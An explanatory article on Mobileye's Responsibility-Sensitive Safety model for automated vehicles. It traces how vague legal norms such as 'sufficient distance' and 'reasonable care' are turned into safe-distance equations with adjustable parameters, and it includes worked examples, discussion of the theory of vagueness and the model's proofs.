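# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: turning vague driving norms into equations with adjustable parameters

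## Why traffic law leaves "safe distance" and "reasonable care" vague

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of safe driving for self-driving cars. Its formulas define when two road users are dangerously close and what each must then do. Lawmakers and judges addressed the same questions long before anyone built such a car, using ordinary words and mostly without numbers.

The main international treaty on following distance is the United Nations Convention on Road Traffic, which states agreed in Vienna in 1968. Article 13 requires a driver behind another vehicle to "keep at a sufficient distance" to avoid a collision if the one in front "should suddenly slow down or stop". To convert that distance into metres, someone must decide how sudden a stop to plan for, how long the driver behind takes to react and how hard that driver then brakes. Article 13 gives no figure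 for any of these.

The next paragraph of the same article gives figures for the vehicles it covers but not for the space their drivers must leave. Outside towns, drivers of vehicles over 3,500 kg or longer than 10 m must leave a space that an overtaking car can enter "without danger". A later, consolidated version of the *Convention on Road Traffic* requires governments to set maximum speed limits for all roads but keeps the sentence on following distance word for word. California's law is no more exact. Under the California Vehicle Code's *Section 21703* (2024), no driver may follow another "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", a wording that dates from 1959.

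The law of negligence underlies the traffic code and requires people who carelessly injure others to compensate them. It rests on a *duty of care*. Lord Atkin gave the classic statement of this duty in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a case about a snail allegedly found in a bottle of ginger beer: "You must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions" that you can reasonably foresee would injure your neighbour. The fuller passage, reproduced in a paper from the Supreme Court of Western Australia, defines your neighbour as anyone so directly affected by what you do that you ought reasonably to have them in mind. On a road, that means more or less everybody nearby. The passage uses "reasonable" or "reasonably" three times but gives no quantity.

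In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the balance that courts look for when they apply this standard. Precautions should avert substantial harm without sacrificing too much else that people care about. Hart observed that a driver gives up almost nothing by stopping, looking and listening where there may be traffic, unless the car is carrying a man who is bleeding to death.

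Learner drivers get a number from their instructor rather than from the treaty. *RSS Explained* (2019), an article by Mobileye, the company that developed RSS, gives the usual advice as "2 to 3 seconds' worth of distance", which many drivers know as the two-second rule. A gap measured in seconds is called a *time headway*, the distance to the car in front divided by one's own speed. At 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, the advice means a gap of 60 to 90 m; at 50 km/h, it means 28 to 42 m. It's a good rule of thumb because the gap increases with speed and drivers don't have to calculate the distance. But it doesn't account for how fast the car in front is going or how hard that car can brake, and the longest recommended gap is 50% longer than the shortest.

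### Vagueness, one step at a time

If 60 m is a safe distance between two cars doing 108 km/h on a dry motorway, then 59.9 m must be safe too. At that speed a car covers the missing ten centimetres in a three-hundredth of a second, and no driver could tell the two gaps apart. By the same reasoning 59.8 m is safe, and after 590 such steps so is 1 m, which the rear car covers in a thirtieth of a second. That conclusion is wrong, but it's hard to say which step was the mistake.

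Philosophers call this a *sorites series*, from the Greek for a heap, because the same reasoning applies to taking grains off a heap of sand. It works on vague words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Much of the vocabulary for discussing such cases comes from Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975).

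For Fine, a *borderline case* of a word is one where it is neither true nor false that the word applies, because the word's meaning doesn't settle the matter. In his invented example, a whole number is "nice" if it is above 15 and not nice if it is below 13. The definition doesn't cover 14, so only a decision can settle whether 14 is nice. A gap of 38 m at 108 km/h is plausibly a borderline case of "sufficient distance". An investigator could measure the gap to the millimetre, test the brakes and time the driver's reactions, and still not know whether the gap was sufficient, because how sudden a stop the driver *ought* to have planned for isn't a fact about the two cars.

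A *precisification* settles the unclear cases by drawing a sharp line, for example by counting gaps of 45 m or more as safe and shorter ones as unsafe. It is *admissible* if it adds to the word's meaning without overturning what the word already meant. The clear cases must therefore stay as they were, which rules out a line at 2 m. Logical connections between the unclear cases must also survive. In Fine's example, a blob of colour on the border between pink and red can become a clear case of either, but not of both. For following distance, the obvious connection is that, other things equal, a longer gap can't be less safe than a shorter one, so a precisification can't make 40 m safe and 41 m unsafe. Many lines are still admissible, including 38 m, 45 m and 52.3 m.

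Fine proposes that a vague sentence is true if it is true on *every* admissible way of making it completely precise. "60 m is safe" is true on all of them, and "1 m is safe" is false on all of them. "40 m is safe" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. The sorites argument fails because it relies on the premise that taking ten centimetres off a safe gap always leaves a safe gap. That premise is false wherever the line is drawn, because every admissible line has a last safe gap just above it. This gap differs from line to line, which is why nobody can name the step where the argument breaks down.

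If this is right, a lawmaker or engineer who settles on 45 m has chosen one of several admissible lines, not discovered where safety begins. None of these lines is truer than the others, so people choose between them on other grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists simplicity, conservativeness and fruitfulness. It isn't always clear which lines are admissible, either. Some people would call 30 m, a headway of one second, a legitimate reading of "safe distance", and others would call it tailgating. Fine calls this *higher-order vagueness*, meaning that the boundary of the borderline cases is itself vague.

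(Fine's theory has competitors, and Fine himself challenged the notion of a borderline case in later work, in 2020. The vocabulary is useful whichever theory of vagueness turns out to be correct.)

### Open texture

Choosing a number resolves vagueness well enough for practical purposes, but it does much less about another kind of uncertainty, *open texture*. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945 for the possibility of a case in which neither a word's established use nor the facts settle whether the word applies (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019, *Open Texture and Analyticity*). "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot," he wrote. He used the example of gold, which chemists can define by its spectrum. That definition seems exact, but suppose somebody found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new sort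 of radiation. Nobody would have decided whether to call it gold, because nobody had thought of such a case.

Hart applied the idea to law with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The rule's makers had decided that quiet in the park mattered more than motorists' convenience, but they had never weighed quiet against a child's fun, so someone has to make that choice when the case arises.

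"Safe distance" is vague about whether 38 m is enough at 108 km/h, and a legislature could remove that vagueness by requiring 50 m from the vehicle in front. But the new rule would still be unclear for a row of lorries running 10 m apart and linked by radio so that they all brake at the same instant. Each lorry might be breaking the rule, or the whole row might count as one of the "combinations of vehicles" that Article 13 already mentions, like a lorry with its trailer, in which case the rule would apply only to the gap ahead of the leader. The 50 m figure doesn't settle this, because the doubt is about what counts as a "vehicle".

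Philosophers disagree about how deep the distinction between vagueness and open texture goes. Fine takes it to be roughly the difference between a word that has borderline cases and one that could have them. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, a later article on the idea's origins, criticizes Waismann for treating open texture as the possibility of vagueness. Traffic law needs only the practical difference. Lawmakers can remove borderline cases in advance by picking a figure, but they can't pick figures for situations they haven't thought of.

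### Rules, standards and the habit of replacing one with the other

Lawyers call a requirement to keep "50 m" a *rule* and a requirement to keep "a sufficient distance" a *standard*. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. With a rule, lawmakers supply the content before anyone acts, for example by setting a speed limit of 90 km/h. With a standard, a judge or jury supplies much of it afterwards, by deciding whether a particular driver's speed was reasonable for the road.

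Kaplow's economic analysis compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to do the research and settle on a figure, while standards cost more to use, because each driver has to work out what "reasonable" demands and a court has to work it out again after a crash. Drivers are also more likely to obey the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. We should therefore expect rules where the same situation comes up often, as it does on roads, since a rule has to be drafted only once. Legislators have replaced many traffic standards with numbers, or added numbers to them.

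The clearest case is Montana, whose daytime speed law in the 1990s set no numerical limit. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997), drivers had to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, their brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the slope and surface of the road and the view ahead. These were sensible safety factors, but the law gave drivers poor guidance. A state safety official quoted in Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* said it worked as an invitation to people who wanted to find out how fast their cars could go. In December 1998 the Montana Supreme Court (1998) ruled 4–3 that the offence was "void for vagueness on its face". According to Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998), the majority objected that motorists had no fair warning of when they were going fast enough to get a ticket. Within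 months the speed limit on the state's interstate highways was 75 mph, day and night.

Britain did something similar with alcohol. Keith Michaels' *A History of Drink Driving Laws in the UK*, an insurance broker's summary, gives the older wordings. From 1960 it was an offence to drive while "unfit to drive through drink or drugs", and a 1962 act made the test whether the person's ability to drive properly was "impaired". The Road Safety Act of 1967 set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, and *Traffic law and road safety research* sets out the evidence that led to the figure. Such a limit depends on a good way to check it. In an anniversary statement published by the Department for Transport, a spokesman for the motoring organisation RAC gave much of the credit to the breathalyser, which let police test drivers at the roadside. The older standard survives alongside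 the limit. Callow (2014), in *The Drink- and Drug-Driving Offences and the Criminal Law Paradigm*, explains that being unfit through drink and being over the limit are both offences in current law, so a driver who is under the limit but can't drive properly because of drink is guilty of the first.

Following distance has mostly stayed a standard, surely in part because a single instrument reading can't show whether a gap is safe. A speedometer or a blood test gives one figure, so a legislature can set a limit on it. A fixed gap in metres would be far too long in a traffic jam and much too short on a motorway. A drafter would need a formula that includes both cars' speeds, the rear driver's reaction time and both cars' braking ability, and few people would want to work that out while driving.

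### What changes when software drives

A computer can work it out at the wheel. It also can't avoid having *some* answer.

A human driver never has to state a threshold. She brakes when the gap looks short, perhaps a bit earlier in the rain, and if it ends badly a court decides afterwards whether that was reasonable. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driving it, takes in a measured gap and a set of speeds many times a second, and each time it either sends a command to the brakes or doesn't. Hold everything else fixed, shrink the gap by ten centimetres at a time as in the sorites series, and at some step the command appears. That step is the threshold. Perhaps a programmer typed it in. Perhaps nobody did, and it came out of training a neural network on recordings of human driving, in which case no one may know what it is until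 somebody runs the test. It is there either way. (A system might instead brake more and more firmly as the gap closes, or include some randomness. Then there is a curve in place of a single line, but the curve is just as definite.)

The gap at which a human driver brakes varies from person to person and from day to day. A manufacturer copies the same program into a whole fleet, so one unexamined line of code becomes the policy of every car, and a regulator or an opposing lawyer can ask to see it. Mobileye describes the difficulty as one of explicit and implicit rules. A machine has no trouble with explicit rules such as a speed limit or a stop sign. "Keep a safe distance" is an implicit rule that depends on common sense and local custom, and somebody has to turn it into something a machine can carry out.

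In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye called the duty of care "elusive" and offered RSS as one mathematical interpretation of it. They wanted the industry and its regulators to agree on minimum safety requirements for every self-driving car, and to have a way to prove that a particular car meets them.

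## How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety turns the norms into equations

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway is surrounded by other vehicles, and if they all close in on it, its driver can't prevent a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this example to show that nobody can guarantee a car will never be in a collision unless it stays parked. They therefore aim for a car that never *causes* a crash and that allows for other people's reasonable mistakes.

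The rules for a self-driving car have to match how people already understand the duty of care, but still let the car merge and change lanes in real traffic. Proving that a car follows them is hard because a move that looks harmless can make a crash unavoidable several seconds later, and nobody can check every possible future.

RSS starts from five common-sense rules, which go roughly like this:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
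2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other people give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do it.

Mobileye describes the first of the five rules as a mathematical version of the two-second rule. The first rule needs the most explanation, and the other four reuse its mathematics.

### The safe distance between two cars in one lane

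Take two cars driving the same way along a single lane, and suppose for now that neither ever reverses. The worst thing the rear car has to plan for is that the front car brakes hard just as the rear car is speeding up. Definition 1 of RSS makes this exact. The gap is safe if the cars would not collide in the following sequence:

- The front car brakes at any rate up to a_max,brake.
- For a response time of ρ seconds the rear car does nothing about it, and may even accelerate at up to a_max,accel.
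- The rear car then brakes at a_min,brake or harder until it stops.

The shortest gap that passes this test is the safe distance, d_min:

d_min = max { 0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) }

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | Measured |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | Measured |
| ρ | Longest time the rear car may take before it starts to brake | Chosen |
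| a_max,accel | Hardest the rear car may accelerate during that time | Chosen |
| a_min,brake | Braking rate the rear car must at least reach afterwards | Chosen |
| a_max,brake | Hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car | Chosen |

The least intuitive of these is a_min,brake, which is how hard the rear car is committed to braking, not the hardest it can brake. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a guide that applies the model to crash types catalogued by the US road safety agency, treats it as the least braking reasonably expected from a human driver.

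The formula is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's. A car that brakes steadily from speed v at rate a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). For the front car, this distance is v_f²/(2 a_max,brake), the last term of the formula.

The rear car's stopping distance has two parts. During the response time ρ, it covers v_r ρ at its original speed, plus ½ a_max,accel ρ² because it is accelerating. It is then travelling at v_r + ρ a_max,accel, and its braking distance is the square of that speed divided by 2 a_min,brake. The initial gap must be at least the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's. If the front car is so much faster that this difference is negative, the formula sets the minimum gap to zero.

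This calculation compares where the cars end up, and they also mustn't collide on the way. Here the derivation relies on a_min,brake being smaller than a_max,brake. Because the front car loses speed faster, once the rear car is the quicker of the two it stays quicker until both have stopped. The gap may grow for a while, but after it starts to shrink it keeps shrinking. It must therefore be at its smallest either at the very beginning or at the very end, and those are the only two moments anyone has to check. (If the rear car has the better brakes, the cars can collide partway through braking even though the formula finds the gap safe, and Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, add a correction for this.)

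Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the result with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving systems. They proved that cars following the lengthwise rules don't collide, and that if d_min were any shorter, some permitted behaviour would lead to a crash.

### A worked example

In this example, both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Hasuo gives example values from a paper on calibrating RSS with recordings of everyday driving: a response time of 0.3 s, a_max,accel of 2 m/s², a_min,brake of 4 m/s² and a_max,brake of 8 m/s².

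In 0.3 s the rear car covers 7.5 m at its original speed and another 9 cm by accelerating, reaching 25.6 m/s. Braking from there at 4 m/s² takes 81.9 m, so it needs 89.5 m in total to stop. The front car stops in 39.1 m. The safe distance is the difference, about 50 m, or a time headway of 2.0 s. The other rows of the table change one value each.

| Values | Rear car stops in | Front car stops in | Safe distance | Time headway |
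|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 89.5 m | 39.1 m | 50 m | 2.0 s |
| ρ raised to 1 s | 117.1 m | 39.1 m | 78 m | 3.1 s |
| a_min,brake raised to 6 m/s² | 62.2 m | 39.1 m | 23 m | 0.9 s |
| a_max,brake unlimited | 89.5 m | 0 m | 90 m | 3.6 s |

The slower response adds about 28 m. Of this, 17.5 m is the distance a car covers in an extra 0.7 s, and the other 10 m or so comes from assuming that it accelerates the whole time. Firmer braking shortens the following distance by about as much. A rear car guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² can follow at less than half the distance.

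With the original values, the formula matches the driving instructor's two seconds at 90 km/h. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the headway rises from 1.3 s at 50 km/h to 2.3 s at 108 km/h. At 108 km/h the safe distance is 70 m, so the 38 m gap discussed earlier as a borderline "sufficient distance" is clearly too short. Raising a_min,brake to 6 m/s² reduces the safe distance to 31 m, which makes the same gap clearly sufficient.

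### Dangerous situations and the proper response

RSS calls a situation *dangerous* whenever the gap between two cars is shorter than the safe distance. The term means only that obligations now apply, so a situation can be dangerous even on a quiet road with both drivers calm. The *danger threshold* is the moment when the gap first becomes too short.

From that moment the rear car must make a *proper response*. For ρ seconds, the only restriction is that it must not accelerate harder than a_max,accel. After that it must brake at a_min,brake or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must not set off until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than a_max,brake.

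The response is often over quickly. Suppose the front car in the example slows to 24 m/s. The safe distance rises from 50.4 m to 53.5 m, so the rear car is too close and has to brake. But the safe distance shrinks as the rear car slows, and by the time it has also slowed to 24 m/s, the safe distance is only 46.9 m. The gap is still nearly 50 m, so the rear car can stop braking.

A car that always responds properly never hits the car ahead. The proof is by induction. From any safe situation, the car either stays safe or gets back to safety without a collision, and the same argument then applies again.

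When the rear car first sets off, the gap must be safe, because a stationary car may not start in a dangerous situation. The cars cannot collide while the gap stays safe, since it has to become too short before it can reach zero. If it does become too short, the rear car had enough room an instant earlier to wait out its response time and brake to a halt, even if the front car braked as hard as a_max,brake allows. The proper response is that manoeuvre, so either the gap becomes safe again along the way, or the rear car stops without hitting anything and waits until the gap is safe.

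That removes the need to check every possible future. As Hasuo explains, RSS replaces a question about what will happen with a condition on speeds and positions that a computer can check now.

RSS also works in heavy traffic, because a car can work out its proper response to each other vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose obligations that don't conflict. If they had also required a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, a car with a braking vehicle in front and a fast one behind would have to slow down and speed up at the same time. Its computer would then have to consider all the vehicles together to resolve the conflict.

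The proof's most important condition is that the front car brakes no harder than a_max,brake. This is an assumption about what the rear driver has to be ready for, not a fact about the front car, which could have racing brakes without the rear driver knowing. Setting a_max,brake very high makes the assumption safer but the driving more timid. With no limit, the rear car has to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, as in the last row of the table. Hasuo adds that the proof leaves out strange but physically possible events, such as a comet bringing the front car to an instant stop.

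The safe distance also depends on the rear car measuring the gap and both speeds correctly, responding within ρ, and achieving a_min,brake, which ice or a steep descent may prevent. The exact braking pattern matters less, because *Vision Zero* (2019), by the three Mobileye researchers behind the original model, extends the definition of safe distance to any braking pattern that engineers specify in advance for each car.

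RSS doesn't specify how a car should drive when the gap is safe, so engineers can leave ordinary driving to a complicated program, perhaps a neural network that nobody fully understands, and use RSS to keep the gap safe. Hasuo describes a simple monitor that checks the safe distance and switches control to an equally simple braking program when the gap is about to become too short, then switches it back when the gap recovers. The proof then needs to cover only the monitor and the braking program.

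### Sideways distance and cutting in

On a road with several lanes, cars can also collide sideways. RSS first converts every position into distance along the lane and position across it, so that a bend counts as straight road. It measures the position across in lane widths, so a car following the edge of a widening lane doesn't count as moving sideways, though it is getting further from the centre.

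The safe sideways distance is calculated like the lengthwise one. It must leave the cars at least a small margin μ apart if both accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways until neither is moving across the road. The margin is needed because no car holds a perfectly straight line, which is also why a car that wobbles by less than half of μ and comes back counts as having no sideways speed.

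As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the response time is 0.5 s and cars can accelerate and brake sideways at 1 m/s². Two cars driving straight alongside each other then need a sideways gap of 0.5 m plus μ. If one is already drifting towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 2 m plus μ.

RSS classes a situation as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, because a collision requires both. Cars level with each other in neighbouring lanes have no lengthwise gap, but nobody considers this dangerous as long as they keep to their lanes. A car directly behind another has no sideways gap, which is fine if it's far enough back. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses this definition.

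Which car must respond, and how, depends on which distance became unsafe last. If two cars were side by side and one drifted toward the other, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so the response is to reduce sideways speed. The car that stayed in its lane has no sideways speed to reduce, so only the car that drifted has to act. If a car closes in on another from behind, the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, and the rear car has to brake.

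This gives "don't cut in recklessly" an exact meaning. Suppose a car moves into a lane 40 m ahead of another car, both travelling at 25 m/s. With the original example values, the safe distance is 50 m, so the car changing lanes has created the danger and has to stop moving across. If a_min,brake is 6 m/s², the safe distance is 23 m, so the cut-in is legitimate and the rear driver is responsible for keeping the gap safe from then on.

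When two cars are approaching each other, both have to stop, so RSS adds their stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. If each is traveling at 25 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² after the usual 0.3 s response time, they need 179 m between them. RSS lets engineers set a gentler braking rate for the car on its correct side of the road and a harder one for the car on the wrong side.

### Right of way

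Cars at a junction follow different routes, so they have no shared "ahead" or "beside". A car coming up a side road has a large sideways speed relative to the main road. If the rules for parallel lanes applied unchanged, traffic on the main road would have to slow down for every car approaching a stop sign.

RSS therefore counts the lengthwise distance between cars on crossing routes as safe in any of these circumstances:

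- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other car's route.
- One car is nearer the crossing, and the other could stop behind it even if it braked hard.
- Given the accelerations RSS allows, the two cars can't reach the same point at the same time.

If the situation then becomes dangerous, who has to brake depends on what had kept it safe until then. If it was safe because the side-road car could still stop, that car has to brake and the main-road car can drive on normally. But if the side-road car had already pulled out with enough room, the main-road car has to brake even though it has priority. If only the timing had kept them apart, both have to brake.

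With the example values, a main-road car doing 25 m/s needs 89.5 m to stop. A side-road driver can pull out if the car is further away than that, and the main-road driver must then make room. This is how RSS formalizes the norm that right of way is "given, not taken", and it treats traffic lights the same way. A green light gives a route priority over routes with a red light, but it doesn't entitle anyone to drive into a car stuck in the middle of the junction.

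Responsibility under RSS doesn't always match ordinary ideas of blame. If a car pulls out against the priority rules but leaves enough room, and the car with priority hits it anyway, the car with priority can be solely responsible under RSS. Mobileye admits that people would often put some of the blame on the car that pulled out. It argues that RSS must never clear a self-driving car that people would blame, but can blame the self-driving car more than people would, because this makes the car more careful.

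### Evasive manoeuvres and pedestrians

The rules so far would let a driver watch a crash happen without trying to avoid it. Suppose a car drifts into your lane and keeps coming. Its proper response is to stop drifting, while yours is only to avoid steering towards it, which you're already doing.

The fifth rule goes further by requiring you to carry out a legal evasive manoeuvre, if one exists, when the other car has failed to respond properly. To find one, RSS predicts that the other car will keep accelerating or braking at its present rate and, if braking, will stay stopped once it stops. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision under this prediction and end in a situation that is no longer dangerous. Its initial acceleration must also respect the proper response to every other road user, so that you don't hit another car while avoiding the first.

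The car may escape by braking, steering or both. Mobileye allows it to cross lane lines or use the hard shoulder if necessary. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) derives safe following distances for a car that plans to swerve instead of brake. Hasuo points out that counting swerves as proper responses makes the safety condition easier to meet.

Pedestrians and cars in car parks don't keep to lanes, so RSS uses the whole range of paths they might take. A car's possible paths are arcs, limited by how quickly it can turn. A pedestrian can change direction by a limited amount during the response time and is then assumed to continue in a straight line. Someone standing still might set off in any direction.

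For a standing pedestrian, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a response time of 0.5 s and a rate of 2 m/s² for both speeding up and slowing down. The pedestrian covers 25 cm while speeding up and another 25 cm while stopping, so cars must be able to stay outside a circle with a 50 cm radius.

The paper's next example, a person running at 10 km/h, contains an error. With the paper's values, its formula gives a distance of about 5 m (1.6 m during the response time and 3.4 m to stop), but the paper gives roughly 15 m, and the Mobileye guide repeats that figure. The error seems to come from not dividing the squared speed by twice the braking rate.

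Priority between cars and pedestrians works as it does between cars. Pedestrians have priority on residential streets, and cars have it on fast roads with a pavement. At a crossing with signals, priority changes with the lights. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light, an approaching car must stop if it is far enough away to do so. If it is too close to stop, it isn't responsible for hitting them.

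### Hidden road users

Drivers who say after a crash that they couldn't see the other person are usually told they should have been more careful. RSS has to specify how careful. It requires drivers to plan for the worst case, except for situations it defines as *unreasonable*. Without that exception, drivers would have to assume that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, and nobody could ever pull out past a building, because there is always some speed at which an unseen car would arrive too soon.

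The definitions depend on the *exposure time*, the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight between two road users. The ordinary rules apply from then on. But the danger threshold may already have passed, in which case the driver has been in a dangerous situation without knowing it.

A situation involves unreasonable speed if a hidden road user's average speed between the danger threshold and the exposure time was outside set limits. Speed along the road and speed across it have separate limits, which can vary with the place and with who has priority. A driver edging out past a building may assume that no hidden car is exceeding the limit for that road. With the example values, the driver needs to see 59 m up the road before pulling out if that limit is 20 m/s, and 90 m if it is 25 m/s.

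If drivers may assume a limit on how fast an unseen car will move sideways, they can pass a parked bus without slowing to a crawl in case a car swings out from in front of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a child behind a parked car, so the driver may assume that the child won't run out. Engineers can set the limits place by place, which matters near a school, where that assumption would be a strange reading of reasonable care. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, explains that a car needs an assumption about how fast a hidden pedestrian might move, based on local norms and behaviour.

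The Mobileye guide has a different rule for the same child. It first works out what full caution would require. A car's front camera may not see a child stepping out between parked cars until the car is 30 cm away, and a car doing just 1 m/s needs more than 40 cm to stop, so cars would have to go slower than walking pace. (The guide uses the mistaken 15 m here, but with 5 m the conclusion still holds for any car passing within 5 m of the parked ones, as most do on a residential street.)

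The guide rejects this as too defensive. It clears a driver who was travelling at a reasonable speed if two conditions hold. First, after the child came into view, the car did not accelerate and braked until it stopped or hit the child. Second, the car's average speed between the child's appearance and the collision was lower than the child's. The second condition is quite strict for a child running at 10 km/h, and a car doing 50 km/h when the child appears would usually fail it.

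**Improper behaviour.** The other kind of unreasonable situation is one that two road users could reach only if at least one of them had failed to respond properly. This category matters when a car follows another that blocks its view. If the follower had to allow for a stationary vehicle just beyond the car in front, it would need room to stop completely. At 30 m/s, even with very strong braking of 10 m/s² and no delay, that requires a gap of 45 m, or 1.5 s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that people on motorways commonly leave much less.

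The definition lets the follower infer what is ahead of the car in front. If that car is travelling at 25 m/s and isn't braking, there can't be a stationary vehicle close ahead of it, because it would already have had to respond. The follower may rely on this inference until it turns out to be false.

It can turn out to be false. For example, the driver in front might not be paying attention and swerve at the last moment, revealing a stationary car 60 m ahead of the follower. Braking at the promised 4 m/s², the follower would need 89.5 m to stop and would crash. Braking at 8 m/s², it would need only 49 m, so it can avoid the crash, and the fifth rule requires it to try.

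These assumptions also create duties. If others may assume that hidden cars keep within the speed limits, each driver has to keep within them when hidden.

### Responsibility and "utopia"

RSS uses these definitions to assign responsibility for a crash. A road user is responsible if it failed to respond properly to the dangerous situation that came before the crash. More than one road user can be responsible, and the model doesn't split the blame into percentages.

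The Mobileye guide tries this on a US government list of 37 pre-crash scenarios that cover about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. The guide leaves out scenarios with only one road user or a mechanical failure. Some results are unsurprising. The rear car is responsible when it runs into the car it is following, and a car that cuts in unsafely is responsible for the resulting crash.

If an overtaking car pulls into the oncoming lane when an approaching vehicle is too close, the overtaking car alone is responsible for a head-on crash. If it pulls out while the distance is still safe and the two then collide, both are responsible, because both had room to brake.

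If all road users can see each other, at least one of those in any collision must have broken the rules. Hidden road users create an exception. Suppose the follower in the last example had crashed because it couldn't stop or swerve. It wouldn't be responsible, because it relied on an assumption that RSS allows. The car that swerved behaved improperly, but it wasn't in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it isn't clear that anyone can blame it.

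In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, *utopia* is the result that there are no collisions if every road user responds properly. For cars that can see each other on a multi-lane road, the proof applies the single-lane induction to every pair of cars. It must also show that the result holds when road users are hidden from each other. Suppose a lorry blocks the view between two cars. The lorry can see both and responds properly to both, so each car has to allow for anything that could be beyond a properly driven lorry, including the other car. Each therefore behaves as if it could see the other. The printed proof covers only views blocked by another road user. When a building blocks the view, safety has to come from speed limits that everyone obeys and assumes others obey.

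The proofs vary in thoroughness. Strauss and Mitsch's computer-checked proof covers only motion along the lane, and they left the rules for sideways motion to later work. For junctions, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that it is "easy to verify" that the induction still holds, but they don't write out the proof. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presented what it calls the first formal framework for proving safety at intersections, six years after the original paper. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the original paper doesn't state its rules in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences mechanically. It translates the rules into a logic of obligation and permission.

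The Utopia result is that all vehicles can meet their RSS obligations at the same time, and that there are no collisions if they do. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* separates the conditional claim from the assumption that all vehicles comply, which may be false. The result doesn't protect a single RSS car among human drivers who brake too hard or drift out of their lanes. The car boxed in on the motorway can still be hit from every side, and RSS guarantees only that it won't be responsible for the collision.

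## The view that the model settles what the norm requires

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call RSS an interpretation of "reasonable care" and don't claim to have discovered what the term really means. They set three tests for whether an interpretation is good enough to use in a car.

An interpretation is *sound* if it agrees with how people already read the law. A model that cleared a driver whom everybody would blame would fail this test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count the utopia result, that no crashes occur if everyone follows the rules, as evidence of RSS's soundness, since it would be strange for a duty of care to allow crashes even when everyone obeyed it.

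*Usefulness* means that the car can still get somewhere. The paper's example of a failure is an interpretation that forbids drivers to affect anyone else. A driver could then change lanes only if the gap were long enough that the cars behind didn't have to change speed. You could defend that as a reading of "reasonable care", but on a busy motorway the car would hardly ever change lanes.

*Efficient verifiability* means that someone can prove that the car follows the interpretation. The rule "never do anything that leads to a crash you'd be blamed for" doesn't meet this requirement, because checking it would mean looking arbitrarily far ahead. RSS meets it because of its inductive proof.

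Mobileye claims that RSS is sound, useful and verifiable. Passing only some of these tests is easy. A car that never leaves the garage is useless, though it is never to blame for a crash and this is easy to verify. A neural network that copies good human drivers might be sound and useful, but it is hard to prove what it will do.

### Why only the numbers would be left to settle

Suppose two people disagree about whether 38 m is a sufficient following distance at 108 km/h. Mobileye's case, at its strongest, is that they agree on what matters. Both accept that the driver behind needs time to react, that faster cars take longer to stop and that the car in front might brake hard. The formula for the safe distance follows from these points by basic physics, so they can disagree only about how quick a reaction to expect and how hard each car will brake.

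The mathematics supports this division. Strauss and Mitsch left the response time and the accelerations as variables throughout their computer-checked proof, so it holds for all positive values in which a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake. If a regulator changes the response time from 0.3 s to 1 s, the proof still holds. In Fine's vocabulary, RSS replaces an endless range of admissible lines with a family of lines that differ only in a few numbers. Weast's slides for NIST, the US standards agency, describe the implicit rules of the road as "flexible, culturally dependent". Under RSS, a country with different driving habits could keep the formulas and change the values.

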